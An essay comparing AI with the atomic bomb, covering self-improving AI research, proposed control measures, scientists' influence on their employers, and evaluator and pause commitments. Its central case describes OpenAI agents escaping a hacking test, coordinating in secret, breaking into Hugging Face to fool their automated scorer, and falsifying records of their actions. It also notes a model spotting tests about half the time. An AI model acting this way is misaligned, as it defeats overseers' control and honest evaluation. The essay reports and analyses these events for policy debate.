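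The paper that GovAI summarises came out on 28 September 2026. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's methods; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but a company could run enough copies of an expert-level AI to match millions of researchers. Those copies would help to build better successors, and years of progress might take months or less. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that everyone signed in a personal capacity, and that some tentative extrapolations have AI doing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

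Hinton and his co-authors don't claim that any of this is certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists the obstacles they acknowledge, including limited computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs. Their paper is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the present, because it describes what might happen once AI can do nearly all of the research. The difference is more one of emphasis. According to GovAI's summary, preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, while Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an open question that depends on unpublished figures.

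In an August 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, measured by combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. In May 2026, Clark put the chance of an AI capable of building its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Even if he is right, AI might not cross the threshold. An AI that builds its successor unaided has replaced the researchers, but progress could still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

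### Control rods for AI

Hinton and his co-authors propose several measures that would act as control rods. Governments could limit how fast AI capabilities grow, monitor the riskiest experiments and prepare ways to shut them down. Companies would have to let auditors track how much of their research they had automated. Some limits already exist, though nobody planned them as safety measures. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

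A control rod is useful only if somebody can move it in time. Fermi had minutes, and he had worked out beforehand at what reading he would act. A government that waited for proof that AI progress had become self-sustaining might get it only after several fast generations of AI systems. It would do better to choose a warning level in advance, such as a doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress while staff and chips grew no faster than before. Reaching that level would not prove that progress had become self-sustaining, but it would be a reason to slow down and find out.

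Fermi also had only one pile to control. An AI company can pause its own training, as OpenAI did with its most capable models in September 2026, but its competitors' systems could go on improving. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that a reactor's uranium bricks will not try to push a cadmium rod back out, whereas an AI might look for a way around any limit on its growth, for instance by stealing computing power from poorly defended machines.

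## A weapon that people use and a system that acts

A nuclear weapon cannot choose a target, and unless it goes off by accident, it does nothing until people decide to use it. The central fear about AI is that a system will pursue aims its developers did not intend. The Los Alamos physicists came closest to this fear when they worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but that would have been a physical reaction with no aims.

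People in the Cold War feared that someone might trigger a doomsday device by mistake. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, notes that even such a device was only an object. Governments keep nuclear weapons secure by controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. With advanced AI, they would also have to control the system itself, which might outwit them.

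### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse of AI, in which a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, is fairly similar to using the bomb. In both cases somebody has to decide to do it, so it matters who has the technology, and governments can threaten to punish whoever uses it. But people could lose control of an AI system without anyone deciding to do harm.

| | Nuclear weapon | Misuse of AI | Loss of control of AI |
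|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what chooses the target | A government | The user | The AI system |
| Does it help if only responsible people have it? | Yes | Yes | Only if they can control it |
| Can the threat of retaliation prevent harm? | Often | Sometimes, if investigators can identify the user | Nobody knows what would deter an AI system |

During the Cold War the United States shared permissive action link technology with the Soviet Union. These coded locks keep unauthorised people from using a weapon. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wants an equivalent for AI that Americans would be glad to see their rivals use. Such a lock would help against misuse by unauthorised people. It would help less against loss of control, because an AI system, unlike a warhead, might itself try to bypass the lock.

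In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is also more concerned about misuse, and the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Such damage is a good reason to guard against misuse, but it doesn't make loss of control less likely.

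Some people think AI is more dangerous than the bomb because it can act. Leaders of nuclear powers have cities to lose, so other countries can deter them, but an AI system might have nothing comparable to lose. It could also copy itself and adapt to attempts to stop it. The Modern War Institute suggests that runaway AI could come to worry policymakers even more than nuclear annihilation did in the Cold War.

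The ability to act makes a system harder to control, but it doesn't by itself make the system more destructive. A bomb can destroy a city as soon as somebody drops it. An AI system would first have to obtain a way to kill on that scale, perhaps by engineering a disease or gaining influence over existing weapons. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024, Klyman and Piliero listed ten differences between the two technologies. They included AI's resemblance to human intelligence and the fact that it had not yet caused mass deaths, but not the possibility that it might act on its own. They mostly recommended norms for how states behave, such as limits on using AI in influence operations. Such norms address misuse, since they bind the people who use AI.

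The bomb and AI could also be dangerous together. In 2026 the Bulletin moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, partly out of fear that governments would bring AI into decisions about nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war but is not about to start one itself, in which case the danger is still a weapon that people use.

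### Reactors, bombs and models

Several critics in Hatz's review object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is useful across the whole economy. The contrast is weaker when AI is compared with nuclear physics as a whole. Joliot-Curie's team hoped to build power stations, and doctors at Berkeley were treating leukaemia with radioactive phosphorus before the war. In the nuclear case, however, the benefits and the dangers come from different products, since neither a hospital's isotopes nor a power station can explode like the bomb at Hiroshima.

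With AI, beneficial and harmful uses often come from the same product. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, which generally receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. A government cannot similarly share an AI model's ability to design drugs while withholding its ability to design poisons.

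The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is not perfectly sharp, because the same centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for a bomb. But inspectors can still measure a physical difference between reactor fuel and bomb material, while nobody can inspect an AI model and find the part that does harm.

Commercial demand makes AI harder to restrict than the bomb was. No business depended on buying bombs, but companies want AI agents that can work for hours without supervision and keep trying when something goes wrong. Those qualities also make an agent harder to stop if it starts doing something it shouldn't.

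### What one explosion settled

Admiral William Leahy, a close adviser to President Truman, told him in 1945 that the bomb would never go off. Trinity and Hiroshima proved him wrong. The Modern War Institute describes the bomb's effect as instantaneous and visible to all, and quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who concluded within a year that the main purpose of armed forces was now to avert wars rather than win them. Hatz, citing Zaidi and Dafoe, reports that the bomb's spectacular impact was also partly why plans for international control were taken seriously.

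Not every nuclear event was so easy to see. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb in 1949, filters on British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion. Some senior officials in Washington still didn't believe it, or didn't want to, until they saw further intelligence. The Modern War Institute doubts that any similar detector will show when a company has built superintelligence, and expects people to recognise it only gradually.

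Hiroshima settled whether an atomic bomb could destroy a city. People disagree about many questions in AI, such as how capable the systems will become and whether developers will be able to correct them, and no single event could answer them all. But an AI system could do something so alarming that sceptics would have to reconsider. By July 2026, some people thought this had happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

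OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, it had told them to behave like attackers but meant to keep them inside a closed environment. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They stole data over several days, and Hugging Face alerted the FBI, according to PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026). OpenAI reportedly did not know that its agents were responsible until Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Five days later OpenAI confirmed that they were, and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes its description of an "unprecedented cyber incident".

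The fullest independent account comes from two employees of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

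OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, and the agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports had said that they did it to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but joined in because they expected it to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

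Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt took no payment from OpenAI and had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they spent only six days at the company. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Outsiders learned most of what they know about this attack because OpenAI let these three people in, whereas anyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima.

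Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, so the attack was not misuse in the ordinary sense. It was not a full loss of control either, since OpenAI could presumably have shut the agents down if it had known what they were doing. But it did not know, and the attack subsided on 12 July largely because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs and the search had found little of use. No bomb test could have gone wrong in this way, since even Castle Bravo exploded where and when its designers chose.

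The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, using means it had not authorised. They had not developed a strange new goal. The attack is therefore good evidence that agents will knowingly break rules to complete a task, and that they can do so in large groups. It is weaker evidence that future systems will try to take power from people, though a system might do that too if it helped with a task.

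### Bad engineering or bad aims

AI safety researchers mostly saw the attack as a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They expect worse incidents as agents become more capable and learn to reason covertly. Security specialists mostly thought a company had neglected basic precautions. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes this split and argues that each side has a point.

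Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues forcefully for the second view in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says basic engineering practice could have prevented the attack, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. She is right that the company could benefit from the story. But OpenAI can be to blame for an attack that its agents carried out against its instructions, just as an owner is responsible when their dog gets through a broken fence and bites someone.

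The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects to descriptions of what the agents "wanted". A virus can cause complex, coordinated damage without feeling anything, and nothing the agents did required them to feel loyalty or fear death. The criticism is fair, but people can worry about loss of control without believing that AI has feelings. The risk depends on whether a system keeps working towards a result when its developers would want it to stop.

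Another version of the analogy compares AI to a nuclear reactor instead of the bomb. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, Perrow argued that complex systems with closely connected parts are bound to fail sometimes in ways nobody foresaw. His argument fits the way small faults at OpenAI combined, but the agents also searched for faults, which a reactor does not do.

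The attack also showed that precautions against misuse can hinder defence. The Trump administration had made American companies limit the hacking abilities of the models they released. As a result, Hugging Face could not use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. One of the attacking models was internal to OpenAI, so limits on released models could not have stopped that model.

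### AI as normal technology

The best-known case against treating AI like the bomb comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but which they still consider "normal." They rejected treating AI as something like a separate species. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that the effects of more capable AI on the world will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks in the way.

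On this view, AI will have no equivalent of the Trinity test. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a May 2025 essay, listed in *At a glance*, that no threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by changing the model, and compare this to trying to design a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes.

By September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had written more than 13,000 words in response to the attack on Hugging Face. AI as Normal Technology concludes that known methods would have prevented the attack, but that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will get harder as agents improve. The two want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards that make companies adopt existing controls. They are cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, control can keep up.

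Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks is stronger for AI's effects on the economy than for loss of control. A hospital has to buy an AI system, test it and retrain its staff, which takes years. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for anyone to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the claim that the attack shows AI is uncontrollable, which is that OpenAI had not used the available controls. But OpenAI is one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, and its failure to use them makes it harder to be confident that others will.

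The July attack can't show whether control will keep up, because the agents were capable and the precautions were weak. Better evidence will come once companies adopt the known methods. The security specialists will have been largely right if agents then stop breaking out, but the alignment researchers will have a much stronger case if well-guarded agents still do.

### Opinion after the attack

The attack does not seem to have changed public opinion much. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the attack. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people, in which 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. If the August poll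 was about as large, that rise could easily be due to chance.

These questions are a rough test, because someone could become more afraid of AI agents without changing their mind about AI in daily life. Many people were also already worried. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that by September most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, and 73 per cent told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Without answers to the same questions from before July, nobody can say how much of that concern came from the attack.

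Alarm peaked two months later, and Franzen attributes it largely to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The attack had more visible effects inside the industry, where OpenAI later paused some of its training and Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share security tools, though Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort.

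Part of the reason is that both camps could have predicted the attack. People who expect AI agents to pursue the wrong aims were not surprised that the agents broke the rules, and people who think AI companies are careless were not surprised that the agents got out. Leahy, by contrast, had predicted that the bomb would fail, and Trinity proved him wrong. Hiroshima also killed tens of thousands of people, while the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody. Klyman and Piliero hope that governments will not need a catastrophe on that scale before they regulate AI.

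### Nuclear winter

In *Today’s AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, the security scholars Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compare AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight around the world and ruin harvests, so people could starve in countries that no bomb had hit. They think AI is more likely to disrupt the world through uncertain chains of effects like these than through one sudden blow. They warn that treating AI like a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

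Their examples are AI-powered disinformation, polarisation from social media algorithms and fake media that weaken democracy. The evidence for some of this is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at 78 election deepfakes in 2024 and concluded that political misinformation was not an AI problem.

Nuclear winter is still a better match than Hiroshima for the state of the evidence about AI. It has never happened, so scientists study it with models and disagree about how severe it would be, much as researchers disagree about advanced AI. But it fits the gradual harms of AI better than it fits loss of control. A nuclear winter would begin with people launching weapons, and the smoke would eventually clear even if nobody controlled it, whereas an AI system that had escaped its developers' control might act to stop them from regaining it.

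## How much say the scientists kept

In 1940 the physicists working on fission decided for themselves what to publish, and journal editors went along. By 1945 the US Army owned the bomb, and the physicists could only advise on its use. They had been influential at first because only they could tell governments whether a bomb was possible. Once the factories were running and the designs were nearly finished, the Army could spare almost any one of them. The work continued after Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944.

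### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory wrote a secret report on the political consequences of the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, chaired the group, which included Szilard. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long by guarding secrets or buying up uranium. Other countries knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had ore of its own. The scientists thought a rival might catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

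A bigger stockpile would not protect American cities, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. If countries could not agree to control the bomb, the only other defence the committee knew of was to scatter American industry and people so thinly that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking.

The committee's advice on how to reveal the bomb depended on the chances of such an agreement:

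- If the chances were good, the United States should first explode a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. Other countries would hardly trust a government that had built such a weapon in secret, used it without warning, and then proposed to abolish it.
- If the chances were poor, the United States should postpone even a demonstration. Other countries would race harder once they knew that a bomb worked, so delay would preserve the American lead.

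The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan was a bad idea whether or not international control of nuclear weapons was achievable. Even someone who cared only about American security could accept this argument. Franck and his colleagues did not rule out bombing Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

The second piece of advice assumed that rivals knew little about the project, but Soviet spies had been reporting on it since 1941. Still, the Soviet Union expanded its own project after Hiroshima, so the committee was right that proof of a working bomb would speed up the race.

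The Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on using the bomb, had its own panel of four scientists: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton. They rejected a demonstration, writing, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use," as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they believed that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender. They may well have been right, since Japan did not surrender at once even after Hiroshima. But Franck's committee wanted a demonstration mainly to help secure a later agreement. It thought military use would destroy the trust that peace required, though the panel thought such use might do the most for peace. The post-war talks on international control failed, as Franck's committee had feared, but the Soviet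 Union also had other reasons for distrust.

The government therefore had advice from two groups of eminent scientists, and it followed the group that agreed with its plans. Compton had appointed Franck's committee and then sat on the panel that rejected its advice. The Army also censored the committee's report, inking out one sentence and softening another, in which the committee had written that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone".

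### A petition that Truman never saw

Szilard had been trying to reach the President since the spring. He arranged to give Eleanor Roosevelt a letter for her husband, but the President died before the meeting. Szilard then took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, and Byrnes refused to pass it on to Truman.

In July Szilard tried a petition, and his first draft opposed any use of the bomb. The final version said that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts 68 signatories to this version, all at the Chicago laboratory. With signatures on other drafts and from Oak Ridge, where the Army separated uranium, the total was between 65 and 150. Many of the project's other workers could not have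 objected to the bomb because they did not know they were working on one.

Eugene Wigner brought the petition to Oak Ridge, where many people signed before the military stopped it. Officers argued that the petition was a security risk because it implied that the Army had a usable weapon. Teller was supposed to circulate it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it by saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Oppenheimer had himself just advised the government to use the bomb, so he evidently objected to some kinds of political advice from scientists more than others. Teller later said he was ashamed that he had listened.

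General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, when Stimson, the Secretary of War, was abroad with Truman. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret.

It might have changed nothing even if Truman had read it. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea but believed the military had decided long before. By July the scientists had little left to withhold, and secrecy prevented them from appealing to the public.

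### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima, the physicists had a public audience. Reporters wanted to know how the bomb worked, and Congress had to decide who would run the factories and laboratories in peacetime. In the autumn of 1945 Truman supported the May-Johnson bill, which according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History would have put atomic energy under military control. Szilard and many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge worked to defeat it, lobbying members of Congress, speaking to reporters and forming a national federation. The bill failed, and on 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a commission of five civilians in charge.

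The scientists were much more successful in these months than in June and July 1945, although they no longer had a scarce skill that the government urgently needed. They could now speak in public, and they were asking Congress to choose between two bills rather than asking an army to give up its weapon.

The scientists won less than they had hoped. The civilian commission went on making bombs, and the Act kept strict secrecy in place. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954. Few of the people who had signed Szilard's petition stayed in weapons work. Some could not get clearance, and others no longer wanted to do it.

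### AI researchers and their employers

A researcher at an AI company can resign, say why, and join a competitor the following week. Rotblat had to promise to give a false reason for leaving, whereas Jacob Coxon posted publicly about his resignation from Anthropic. But The Hill reported that in 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

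AI companies compete hard for researchers, so even the threat of leaving has some effect. Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that after a few have done this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious motive for telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible. The Los Alamos physicists lacked this leverage because they had no rival employer.

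Rival employers can also weaken a refusal. When Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Employees of the two companies wrote that the government was trying to divide the industry by making each company fear that another would give in.

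### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing such research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

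*Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) recorded 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. The next day the number was above 1,200, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and the programmer Simon Willison gives a count of 1,324. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (The Decoder) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

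Groves did his best to suppress Szilard's petition, whereas Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' 2026 letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That support made the letter hard to ignore, but it may also help explain why the letter asks so little of the companies. The employees asked their government for tools that nobody would have to use, while Szilard had asked his not to do something it was about to do. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like AI companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

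### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Amodei asked more of his own company in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of progress. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that governments might first have to exempt them from some antitrust rules, because competitors can break the law by agreeing to hold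 back a product.

On 29 September six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

Anthropic began letting in outside evaluators on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can redact their findings but not veto them, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Franck and his colleagues had no such right when the Army inked out their sentence.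 Earlier in the week of 15 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also still choose their evaluators.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with a programme involving four organisations, including METR. It is narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. In the same story, reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. Transluce, one of the evaluators, describes a pilot of only six weeks in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

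OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme plausibly meets those commitments but clearly doesn't meet those made by Altman, the company's chief executive. He also thinks it is valuable because nobody forced OpenAI to do it. Still, the accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to cite than Altman's own commitments.

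### Pauses that companies can end

In August, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test Astra further. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, calls the decision expensive and admirable. She adds that outside testers then told the company they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, but OpenAI released it anyway.

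In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead by 19 November. Customers therefore waited only weeks longer for a new model.

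Anthropic had once made a firmer promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have similarly allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

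Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had forced it to. It also bars each new leading model from helping to develop its successors for 14 days, except in safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's managers can therefore end them whenever they want, whereas the old promise set out in advance when the company would have to stop. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find that out.

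### Do AI scientists have more power than the physicists?

The very few AI scientists who run companies seem to have far more power than the physicists did. Amodei delayed his company's next model by six weeks, whereas Szilard could not delay the bomb at all. Most of the people who signed the July letter, however, have managers who answer to investors. Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public on 19 November.

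Even the executives control only their own companies. Suppose that the leading company would build some dangerous system in month 12 and its closest competitor in month 15. (These numbers are invented.)

| How long the leader waits | When the system arrives if only the leader waits | When it arrives if both wait |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| 6 weeks | Month 13.5 | Month 13.5 |
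| 6 months | Month 15 | Month 18 |

A company that waits alone can delay the system by no more than its lead, and if it has no lead, it delays only its own products. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on his essay. The gap may now be smaller. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's newest model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google released two models at about the same time.

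The Army could replace any one physicist, but the scientists at Los Alamos could have held up the bomb in 1943 by all refusing to work, because nobody else was close to building one. They never tried to use this collective power, partly because most of them wanted the project to succeed. Researchers at a single AI company lack that power, since a strike there would mostly help its competitors. They could slow the technology down only by acting together with researchers at many other companies. The July letter is a small step in that direction because people at more than one company signed it.

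AI scientists therefore have more say than the physicists did over what their employer builds next, but less over whether anyone builds it. This explains why so many of them are asking for government action. The physicists of 1945 wanted to take atomic energy away from the military, while the signatories of 2026 want a government to use a power that no company has. So far the federal government has shown little interest in using it. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes how Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation of AI and prefers voluntary screening of new models to strict rules. California, however, sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

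### Warnings that are good for business

Unlike Franck's committee, AI executives sell the technology they warn about, and some sceptics think the warnings help them by making the product sound powerful and distracting from harms it is already causing. The warnings could also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said Amodei's November proposals would let the established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger.

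Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of hype and regulatory capture. He responds that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also wants his proposed law to apply only to the companies with the most advanced models, so a small company would not have to pay for it. Le Pogam could answer that a small company would have to pay as soon as it caught up.

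The accusation is weakest against the warnings themselves. A warning can be true even if someone profits from it, and people who sell no AI give stronger ones. Aaron Scher of MIRI, for example, told TVW that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. The accusation is stronger against particular proposals. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. The wait would also delay Anthropic, which counts in his favour. But if every company has to wait equally long, whoever is ahead when the law takes effect is more likely to stay ahead.

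Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The same caution applies to the laws these companies propose, so legislators need evidence from outside the companies as well. The evaluators could supply some of it if the companies let them publish their findings. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI also released data on how well its successive models predict text and suggested using such figures to pace development. If other companies did the same and outsiders could verify the numbers, Congress could judge a limit on the pace of development without having to decide whether Amodei or Altman was sincere.

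## International control: uranium and computing chips

Franck's committee cared how the United States first used the bomb because it hoped for an international agreement afterwards. Niels Bohr had been asking for one since the spring of 1944. International control, as the idea became known, meant that an international body, rather than individual states, would own or supervise atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Bohr met Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations.

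In a memorandum for Roosevelt, Bohr asked for a full exchange of scientific information and some "guarantee of common security". He did not say who would inspect what, or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. He left his meeting with the president thinking he had impressed him. But Roosevelt disliked contradicting people to their faces, and had mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. Soviet spies were already obtaining some of this information, so Bohr's proposal would have given away less than it seemed to.

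Others in the government reached similar views. In a September 1945 memo, Vannevar Bush told Truman that the bomb was useless as a threat in negotiations, because "there is no powder in the gun, for it could not be drawn". Wellerstein, who quoted the memo to Grace, says that even military men commonly supported international control just after the war. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, came to support it once he found that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. In December Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy.

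### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee led by his deputy Dean Acheson and by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Consultants led by Oppenheimer prepared the plan, and the committee finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March.

The consultants did not think inspection would be enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes their fear that inspectors would not know enough to recognise threats as they arose. They proposed this instead:

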